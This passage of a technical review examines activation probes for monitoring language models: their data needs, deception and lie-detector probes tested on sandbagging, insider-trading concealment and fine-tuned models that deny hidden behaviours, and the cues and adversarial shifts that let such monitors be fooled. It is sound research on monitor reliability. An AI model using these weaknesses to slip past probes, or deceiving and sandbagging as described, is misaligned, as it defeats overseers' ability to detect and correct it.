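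Checkervarty also had language models search for conversations that a probe misclassified, then added these to the training data and retrained the probe. Ten rounds with the detailed description raised the AUROC by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. No probe trained this way reached a higher final AUROC than the best probe trained on prompted data for the same concept.

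Which model generates the best training data can depend on the number of examples. With the detailed prompt for instruction-following, probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's data scored 0.08 higher than those trained on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's at 80 examples, but 0.05 lower at 590. A developer who chose a generator from the 80-example results would have picked the worse one for 590 examples.

Probes can also be trained on generated data first and then on a few real examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o. They then continued training on small balanced samples of conversations from the test sources. As few as 32 of these conversations improved the probes, and with more, the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B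 prompted to classify the conversations. The generated data helped less as the number of added conversations grew, but it still helped at 256.

### When positive examples are rare

These studies mostly used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. But a developer looking for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary transcripts and only a few confirmed positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this case with 1 to 10 positives. They probed Gemma-2-9B for spam in emails, and Llama-3.3-70B for honesty on a benchmark that establishes what the model believes and then pressures it to say something else. For each task, they used either as many negatives as positives or a larger set, with 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty.

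The table gives the average change in AUROC and in recall at a 1% false-positive rate from using all the negatives instead of a balanced set, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of positives a probe catches when its threshold flags 1% of negatives. The text-message test used the probes trained on emails.

| Test | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
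|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives clearly help on the original tasks when positives are very scarce. The earlier calculation of sampling noise makes a gain of this size plausible. In that example, which has 4,096 dimensions and class means eight standard deviations apart, a mean-difference probe trained on five examples per class has a cosine of 0.19 with the true direction and an AUROC of about 0.86. With 1,750 negatives and the same five positives, the AUROC rises to about 0.94, although the cosine rises only to 0.27.

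The extra emails did not reliably help with text messages, and recall fell slightly. Adding ordinary emails gives a better estimate of what ordinary emails have in common, but some of what they share may be irrelevant to ordinary text messages.

A probe trained on 5 positives and 1,750 negatives could achieve a low training loss by scoring every example as negative. Tyagi and Heimersheim avoided this in their linear probes by giving each positive a larger weight in the loss. They did not report doing so for attention probes, which had a lower AUROC with unbalanced data. Probes on larger Qwen3 models generally needed fewer positives, though the trend was uneven.

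In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote new spam emails based on the real positives. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 probe designs, tripling worked best. Increasing the number of positives 10 or 20 times made performance worse, particularly when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, so the probes may have begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

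These results are encouraging, but spam is a simple concept that a modern model recognises easily, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked. Deception may be like instruction failures, which come in many kinds, where training a probe on one kind doesn't help it detect the others. Ten positive examples could easily miss most of the kinds of deception.

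### Probe designs that need fewer labels

The way a probe combines tokens affects how much data it needs. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens worked best on small training sets. Attention probes and probes that weight tokens by their scores overtook averaging only once they had enough data. An attention probe has twice as many weights to estimate because it has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to score them.

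Another approach is to ask the model about the concept before reading its activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trained a logistic probe on the last token. They compared this prompted probe with an ordinary last-token probe on GPT-4o, using four tasks: harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

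The prompted probe was generally the most data-efficient method, and its lead over the ordinary probe was largest when there were few positive examples. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. However, the prompted probe requires more compute, because the model has to process the text again with the question added.

A developer with very few labels may not need a probe. Comparing the model's own scores for "Yes" and "No" requires no training examples, and the probes generally beat this baseline only when they had enough data. For wrong answers to factual questions, however, every type of probe did much better than asking the model. In these experiments, labelled examples were more useful for training a probe than for prompting. Putting 1 to 32 of them into the prompt did not improve the model's answers, and for harassment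 and violence more examples tended to make the answers worse.

Researchers also hoped that sparse autoencoders would reduce the need for labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns thousands of features, or even a million, from unlabelled text and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. People can often interpret these features. If one already matches the concept, a probe should need only a few labels to find it.

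In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They selected the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes and trained a logistic probe on them. For each dataset, they then chose the method with the best validation score, first from five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the activations, and again with the sparse-autoencoder probes added. They compared the test scores of the two choices.

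Adding the sparse-autoencoder probes gave no average improvement at any of 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, or when the share of positives varied from 5% to 95%. With very few examples, most methods had a perfect validation score, so validation could not identify the best one. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the sparse-autoencoder probes, which were chosen in most cases at the smallest sizes. A developer with a dozen labels would have the same difficulty choosing between any other methods.

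Tillman and Mossing reported more favourable results. On most of their tasks, a sparse-autoencoder probe that took each feature's highest value across all tokens beat an ordinary last-token probe. This advantage may come from using the whole text. In a similar comparison on 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the sparse-autoencoder probe won on 19.6% of them, but on 8.7% once they added attention probes, which also use the whole text. Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention probe, so their results don't show that the features themselves reduce the number of labels needed.

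### Wrong labels

Random labelling errors also increase the number of examples a probe needs, because they shorten the mean difference. If a fraction φ of the labels in a balanced dataset are flipped, the expected length of the mean difference shrinks to 1 − 2φ times the original. The sampling noise stays about the same, so the probe needs 1/(1 − 2φ)² times as many examples to reach the same cosine with the true direction. That is 1.6 times as many with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.8 times with 20% and 25 times with 40%.

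Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels at random and tested the probes on correct labels. They compared logistic regression with one sparse-autoencoder probe, because they could not rely on corrupted validation data to choose between methods. The sparse-autoencoder probe again gave no average improvement. However, in a project on detecting personal information, the AI interpretability company Goodfire reports that its sparse-autoencoder probes did better with noisy labels and when moving from generated to real data. Kantamneni and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for a general rule because it covers 113 datasets, but one application can still be an exception, especially if its label errors are not random.

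Labelling errors in real datasets often follow a pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues examined CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time. CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical, but a logistic probe trained on the original labels gave it an 89% probability of being ungrammatical, so the probe had not copied the error.

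This suggests that the labels in a small dataset can be checked with little effort by training a probe on part of the data and rereading the held-out examples where it confidently predicts a different label. The probe is sometimes wrong, so its predictions shouldn't replace the labels automatically.

### What a plateau leaves open

A learning curve that has levelled off shows that more data from the same source would barely raise the probe's score, but the probe's direction may still change a lot. In the earlier example, a probe classified 99% of new examples correctly although its direction was 55 degrees off.

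Probes can also reach similar scores with very different directions. Checkervarty calculated a mean-difference direction for each kind of generated conversation and found that the directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular. Yet for high-stakes situations, the direction from one kind ranked conversations of the other kinds with an AUROC of 0.95. Sampling noise may explain part of the angle, since a generated set contains only about 75 examples per class of each kind. Such directions transferred much less well on real conversations, with an AUROC of 0.62.

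A learning curve may level off at a high score because the probe has learned a feature other than the concept. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop. A single sparse-autoencoder feature that responded mostly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, and the logistic probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text. On three datasets of news topics, a single feature reached an AUROC of about 0.99 by tracking the length of the text. Training on more examples with the same pattern would strengthen a probe's reliance on the wrong feature.

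AUROC can level off before a monitor is good enough to use. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on their test sets, but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. In the honesty experiment with 50 to 150 positives, extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.007 but raised recall by 0.041. A developer who plans to use a strict threshold should therefore also plot recall at that threshold.

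A plateau on one kind of data does not predict performance on another. Checkervarty's probe for unjustified refusals, one kind of instruction failure, had levelled off by 60 examples generated with a prompt written only for that kind. A probe trained on real refusals was close to chance on all five other kinds of instruction failure.

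## Tests on data the probe was not trained for

Testing a probe on text from another source can show that it relies on a cue such as punctuation or length, but only if that cue is absent from the new text or paired with the opposite label.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested truth probes on new topics. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and companies. They then trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for the language model OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. For OPT, it ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities.

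For five of the six topics, however, the false statements were all made by replacing a value in a true statement with one from another row of a table. These false statements therefore tended to link things that rarely occur together, so a probe that measured association instead of truth could have passed the test.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained similar probes on LLaMA-30b and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three late layers.

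| Test statements | Ordinary | Negated | Negated, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so most of the scores in the third column are worse than chance. Negation reverses a statement's truth value, so a probe that ignored negation would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, which is 100% minus its score on the ordinary ones. The probes responded to negation in some cases, but too rarely to beat chance.

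For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the ordinary version of every test statement to the training data, along with negations from the other subject. The probes tested on facts had 550 labelled negations about companies, about 3% of their training set, which may have been too few. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trained on both affirmative and negated statements and reported 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

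*How well do truth probes generalise?* covers larger changes of data. It describes about 1,500 linear probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, each trained on one of 18 datasets and tested on the others. Of the probes from middle and late layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. The best one, a mean-difference probe, recovered 93% on average. However, a weak probe can score well on this measure. If the best directly trained probe is 65% accurate, a probe with 52% accuracy has recovered 80% of that, even though it is only two percentage points above chance.

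Linear discriminant analysis, which learns the filter, did better than the mean difference on the dataset it was trained on but worse on others. One of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* replied that they had found the same. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns, because the noise that a filter cancels in one dataset may be correlated differently in another.

### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

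A model may also state a falsehood because it is playing a character who believes it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on this case. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and two Gemma models system prompts for 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they collected one answer from the model as an ordinary assistant and one in character, for 8,916 answers in all. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant consistently says by default. The user reads the same falsehood whether or not playing a role counts as lying.

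When each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, most of the earlier probes had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. But the system prompt alone gave away the label. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that only the answers differed. They then built three datasets in which a feature that usually accompanies truth accompanies falsehood instead:

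- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer more likely.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to express it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

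The table shows the AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for five of the earlier probes and a new one. Each row describes the probe's training data.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, with negations | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
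| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe trained on replies to the same prompt could not use the prompt to predict the label, and its score hardly changed when both answers followed the character's prompt. It had by far the largest training set, with 129,776 replies, but did worst on compliance, ranking nearly every correctly formatted wrong answer above the right one. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because truth and compliance were presumably correlated throughout.

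The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple facts. In a third of its training examples, a system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, and either the right or the wrong answer follows. The label depends only on whether that answer is true. The false answer in these examples is both compliant and likely, so the perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising. The 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, although truth also conflicts with compliance and likelihood in that test.

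Other misleading features probably remain unidentified. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three reversed datasets, but its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

The second row of the table is a version of a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the model reads each factual statement twice, once after being told to pretend to be honest and once after being told to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations on the statement which instruction the model was given. Its training data exclude the last five tokens, so they include "The blue whale is the…" but not the ending that would show whether the statement is true. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then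 tested the probe on very different behaviour, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging), and reported AUROCs above 0.96.

They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%, while the AUROC stayed the same.

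Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, factual statements, layer and choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the topic and form of the statements 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. This makes sense because the two classes contain the same statements and differ only in the instruction, so changing the statements' subject gives the probe little new information about deception.

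They then wrote instruction pairs for specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The default pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. A single pair chosen on validation data reached 0.721, and the best pair for each dataset averaged 0.797. On one dataset about lying under pressure, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697 with a pair written for that type of lie.

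The 0.797 is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair for each dataset after seeing the test results. With more than 20 pairs, the best score would beat the default even if the pairs differed only by chance. In a fairer test on synthetic data, they chose the pair in advance based on the known type of deception, and it often beat the default. This supports matching a probe to a specific threat, but the developer has to know what kind of deception to expect.

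*Did you lie?* also tests whether probes trained on prompted lies can detect lies that a model has learned in training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 versions that each deny a hidden behaviour when asked about it. One version treats the user as female. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked, it says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only examples in which the model mentioned the hidden belief in its written reasoning, as evidence that the denial was a lie and not just a trained response.

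The table gives results for the instruction-pair probe and for a probe that reads activations while the model answers "Did you lie?". Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a probe classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
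| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The two probes rank trained lies equally well, but the instruction-pair probe classifies them with accuracy close to chance. Cooney and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary replies, and this threshold worked poorly for the trained lies. A developer with some labelled examples of such lies could regain some of the lost accuracy by adjusting the threshold.

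The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the instructions about the user's gender in a prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them, the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the instruction-pair probe was still near chance. Fine-tuning probably explains the drop for the "Did you lie?" probe, but the instruction-pair probe may not work on this kind of lie at all.

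*Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports an even less favourable result across five models and three datasets. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on their own dataset but 0.468 on the other two. Only 11 of the 30 transfer tests were below 0.5, so those 11 must have averaged 0.41 or less. The same post reports that Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight behaviours and found that performance dropped most for deception when the subject area changed.

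Training and test data often also differ in who wrote the text. Natarajan and colleagues train their probes on fixed statements inserted as the model's reply, but their test sets contain replies the model wrote itself. The kind of deception changes too, so these comparisons don't show how much of the drop in performance comes from training on text the model didn't write.

### A better direction in the same activations

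When a probe fails on new data, either the activations lack the information or the probe uses the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. They trained logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for a role-playing dataset and tested them on three others. The AUROC was 0.874 on the dataset where the model answers a direct question about insider trading, 0.706 on the one where it reports on insider trading, and 0.606 on the one where it sandbags.

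Yoo and Skapars then calculated the principal components of the role-play activations, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the top 100 and trained new probes on each target dataset using only those components. The AUROC was 0.869 on sandbagging and at least 0.936 on the other two datasets, so the 100 components contained enough information to classify examples from all three.

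This result alone doesn't show that the role-play data could have produced a good probe, because a probe trained on a target dataset may rely on patterns specific to that dataset. Yoo and Skapars therefore searched for a subset of components on which a role-play probe would transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled target examples. At each step, they learned the probe's weights from the role-play data alone. They stopped when no component improved the AUROC by more than 0.001 and tested the final probe on target examples not used in the search.

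The search selected an average of 8 components for the direct question, 15 for the report and 14 for sandbagging. The AUROC rose to 0.929 for the report and 0.832 for sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those datasets. Removing components cannot add information, so a direction that transfers must already have been available to the original probe, but training on role-play produced a different one.

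For example, suppose one component represents deception and has a mean of 1 for deceptive replies and −1 for honest ones. Another represents something specific to role-play and has means of 2 and −2. Both have independent noise with variance 1. The best probe for the role-play data weights the components in the ratio 1:2 and has an AUROC of 0.999. In the new dataset, the second component's means are −1 for deceptive replies and 1 for honest ones, so the same probe has an AUROC of 0.26. A probe that uses only the first component has an AUROC of 0.92 on both datasets.

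Choosing components by validation on role-play would rule out the better subset in this example, because dropping the second component lowers the role-play AUROC from 0.999 to 0.92. Yoo and Skapars had a similar problem finding the useful components without target labels. Choosing the components with the most variance worked only for the direct question, where transfer was already good. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe did no better than using all the activations. Even choosing those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target gave an AUROC below 0.5 for sandbagging.

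They had more success with a language-model judge. For each component, the judge read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should generalise. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs. A probe trained on these had an AUROC of 0.881 for the report, which closes 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search. For sandbagging, its AUROC was 0.662, which closes only 25% of the gap.

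The judge's method is more useful because it needs no examples from the target. The search is better seen as an upper limit because it uses target labels to choose 14 components out of 100. There are about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to make that choice, so the labels contribute a lot to the probe even though they do not set its weights. Yoo and Skapars used only one model and one training dataset, and did not test whether the selected components affect the model's behaviour.

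### Surface cues in text datasets

Probes for harmful requests show more directly how much a probe can learn about wording from its training set. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of ordinary prompts, using seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy was almost always above 99% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but between 0% and 43% on AdvBench and HarmBench, two other collections of harmful prompts.

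Both collections contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy is the share of prompts that a classifier flags at its original threshold. Some of the fall in accuracy could come from a shift in all the scores, as with the trained lies, rather than from a reduced ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested what the classifiers respond to.

The simplest comparison was with naive Bayes, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. Word and phrase counts are therefore enough to classify most of these prompts correctly. This doesn't prove that the probes rely on wording, but it means their in-distribution accuracy is no evidence that they detect harm.

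In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless prompts to change their structure, the classifiers flagged at most 17%. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

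The results on the harmless versions are strong evidence that the classifiers rely on form, because these versions keep little else of the original prompts. The results on the paraphrases are harder to interpret because GPT-4o may have changed the vocabulary and style as well as the structure, and any of these changes could explain the classifiers' improvement. A developer could reduce this reliance on form by adding the harmless versions to the training data, so that a prompt's form no longer predicts its label.

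Probes meant to detect a model's hidden intentions can also rely on what is written in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as the system prompt or written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it, the AUROC for sandbagging was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. A developer who could read the revealing text might not need a probe, so the filtered score better measures what the probe adds.

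### Long prompts and conversations in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied the changes in input that matter when a company runs probes on user traffic. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the training prompts were short, but real prompts can contain entire code repositories. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

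The table shows the errors on long prompts and on conversations with several turns. The harmless conversations are about security but never become malicious. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on short prompts in every row except the last.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
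| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Attention within short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. If a harmful request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, raising the score of each harmful token by 90 raises the average by only 0.01.

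Attention weights help less when the prompt is long. For those 100 tokens to get half of the total weight, each needs about 9,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Since the weights are exponentials of the attention scores, each token's score has to be 9.1 higher. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a difference of 2.2 would be enough.

Taking the highest score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. The windowed probe is a compromise that calculates an attention-weighted average over every run of 10 tokens and takes the highest, so one stray token usually has less effect. It did almost as well on long prompts as a probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train.

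The long-prompt failure therefore came mostly from how the probes combined tokens, and a better design, the windowed probe, fixed it without new labels. The windowed probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included some. It also flagged more harmless conversations than the ordinary attention probe (11.5% compared with 3.3%), but all the percentages in that column are multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of only about 61 conversations. The difference would then be five conversations.

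Kramár and colleagues also combined the windowed probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini. The combination had a lower overall error than either alone, although the uncertainty was large. Google used these findings when it deployed probes for user-facing versions of Gemini. However, many deliberate attacks still got past every method.

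### Numerical differences between runs

Even the same prompt can produce slightly different activations in deployment, because a graphics processor rounds numbers as it adds them, and the order in which it adds them can depend on how many prompts it handles at once. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on sentiment and spam probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, varying the batch size and the numerical precision.

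When the probes were applied to the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of their classifications changed between runs. With 32-bit numbers, varying only the batch size changed no classifications in 201,960 comparisons. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size typically moved activations by about 1% of their length, which was rarely enough to change a classification.

Rounding matters more once the model starts generating text. A tiny numerical change can alter which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the text then continues differently. With the 16-bit format, changing the batch size changed the generated text by the 20th token in a quarter of cases. Across all the comparisons at that position, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed where the text had differed, and 0.15% where it had matched. Accuracy moved by 0.3 percentage points on average, because nearly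 as many verdicts changed from wrong to correct as from correct to wrong.

A developer can therefore train a probe for prompts under one configuration and use it under another with little risk. If the probe reads replies, saving the generated text along with the verdict is safer, because a second run may produce a different reply. Khatri's tasks were easy, and verdicts would probably change more often for a concept with many examples near the decision boundary.

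### What different test sets can show

*Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* observes that studies commonly validate lie detectors on datasets closely related to the training data. The least demanding tests use data from the same generator as the training data. Abdelwahab and colleagues, for example, had one copy of GPT-4o write all their positive examples and another write the negative ones. Their paired sentence patterns remove differences in structure, but not in vocabulary. In one pair about ambition, the positive example is "I aim to reach a million followers this year", and the negative one is "I need the followers to see this".

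If GPT-4o often writes "aim" when asked for examples of ambition, a high test score may show only that the probe recognises GPT-4o's positive examples. Using a different generator for the test set would help, though two language models may share some habits. Text by people who never saw the generator's prompt is a stronger test.

Reversing a suspected cue's relation to the label gives more specific information, especially when combined with a test that keeps the usual relation. Suppose the concept adds a or −a to a probe's score and the cue adds b or −b, with the same normally distributed noise in both tests. The gap between the classes' mean scores is then proportional to a + b when the cue agrees with the concept and to a − b when it is reversed. If the AUROCs are 0.98 and 0.10, the corresponding standard normal quantiles are 2.05 and −1.28, which give a = 0.39 and b = 1.67 in the same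 units.

This probe's score depends about four times as much on the cue as on the concept. The concept still has an effect, since the probe's AUROC would be 0.65 if the cue were the same in every example. An AUROC near zero on a reversed test, like those for compliance, therefore shows only that the cue has a larger effect than truth, which may still affect the score.

A reversed test can only cover a cue that someone has thought of. Real traffic includes cues that nobody anticipated, but a drop in performance there does not identify its cause, because many things change at once. Of these tests, only real traffic shows how many false alarms a monitor will raise in use, since that number depends on the mix of ordinary text that users send.

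## What adversarial examples do to a probe and its direction

The cues a probe relies on fail by accident in real traffic, but an attacker can search for the weakest one. An adversarial example is an input or activation that someone has deliberately changed to make a classifier err. An attacker who uses one against a trained probe exploits faults in the probe's direction without changing it. Including an adversarial example in the training set does change the direction, and can improve it.

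### Crossing the boundary after training

An activation h lies |w·h + b|/‖w‖ from the probe's decision boundary. The shortest shift that changes the probe's classification has this length and is parallel to w.

In the example with 102 points, two borderline examples turned the max-margin direction to (1, 2), although the concept lies along (1, 0). With w = (1, 2), a positive at (1, 0) scores 1 and lies 0.45 from the boundary. An attacker can flip the probe's classification by lowering only the nuisance coordinate by just over 0.5. At (1, −0.51), the score is 1 − 1.02 = −0.02, so the probe classifies the example as negative even though its concept coordinate is still 1.

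With the mean-difference direction, (150.5, 1), a nuisance shift has to be about 150 to change the probe's classification. The shortest shift that changes it has a length of 1 and runs almost exactly along the concept axis, so the attacker has to remove the concept. In general, a positive at (x, 0) needs a nuisance shift of x/tan θ, where θ is the angle between w and the concept axis. For the default logistic probe, which is 14 degrees off that axis, the shift is about 4.

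The max-margin probe is the easiest to fool, even though its boundary is the farthest from the nearest training examples. The borderline examples are 1.12 from its boundary, compared with 0.51 for the mean-difference probe. But the hundred ordinary examples are only 1.34 from its boundary, compared with 3.00 for the mean-difference probe.

Scarce labels have a similar effect in high dimensions. The table uses the earlier mean-difference probe in 4,096 dimensions, with class means eight standard deviations apart. The example being shifted is an average positive one, four standard deviations from the true boundary. The last column shows how far the shortest shift that flips the probe's prediction moves the example towards that boundary.

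| Examples per class | Accuracy on new examples | Shift needed if the concept stays unchanged | Progress towards the true boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83% | 1.0 | 6% |
| 64 | 99% | 2.8 | 33% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 8.0 | 80% |
| 4,096 | 99.996% | 22.6 | 97% |

Training a probe on 4,096 examples instead of 64 raises its accuracy by only one percentage point but makes the shift needed to fool it eight times as long. With 64 examples, that shift is about 4% of the typical length of the noise in an activation, so a probe can be almost perfect on ordinary text and still be easy to fool on purpose.

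These numbers are for the worst case, in which the attacker can edit activations directly. An attacker who can only change the prompt is limited to activations that the model produces for some text. Even so, Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Fooling the model or fooling the probe

An attacker who changes the input may cause the model itself to represent it wrongly, and a probe may then correctly detect what the model represents. Experiments with image classifiers give some idea of the layers at which this happens.

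One such classifier identified fruit and vegetables using the vision encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. The experimenters trained a separate logistic probe for each simple concept, such as "yellow" or "sphere", at each layer. They then altered a picture of a lemon until the classifier identified it as a tomato. At the last layer, the "ovaloid" score fell and the "sphere" score rose, but at the first layer and a middle one, the "sphere" score barely changed. When they altered a picture of a lemon until the classifier identified it as a banana, the "yellow" score stayed constant at all three layers, presumably because both fruits are yellow.

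*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) describes a similar case in a ResNet image classifier. Units that respond to "blue" still responded after an attack changed the classification from "airliner" to "seashore", because blue is associated with both sky and sea.

Although the last-layer probe misclassifies the lemon, it may accurately reflect the model's representation, which is now of something round. Disagreement between early and late probes could therefore be treated as a sign of an attack. Kim and colleagues had earlier made a related suggestion, after altering a noise image and an ordinary photograph until a network classified both as zebras. The concept scores of the altered images still had a different distribution from those of real zebra pictures.

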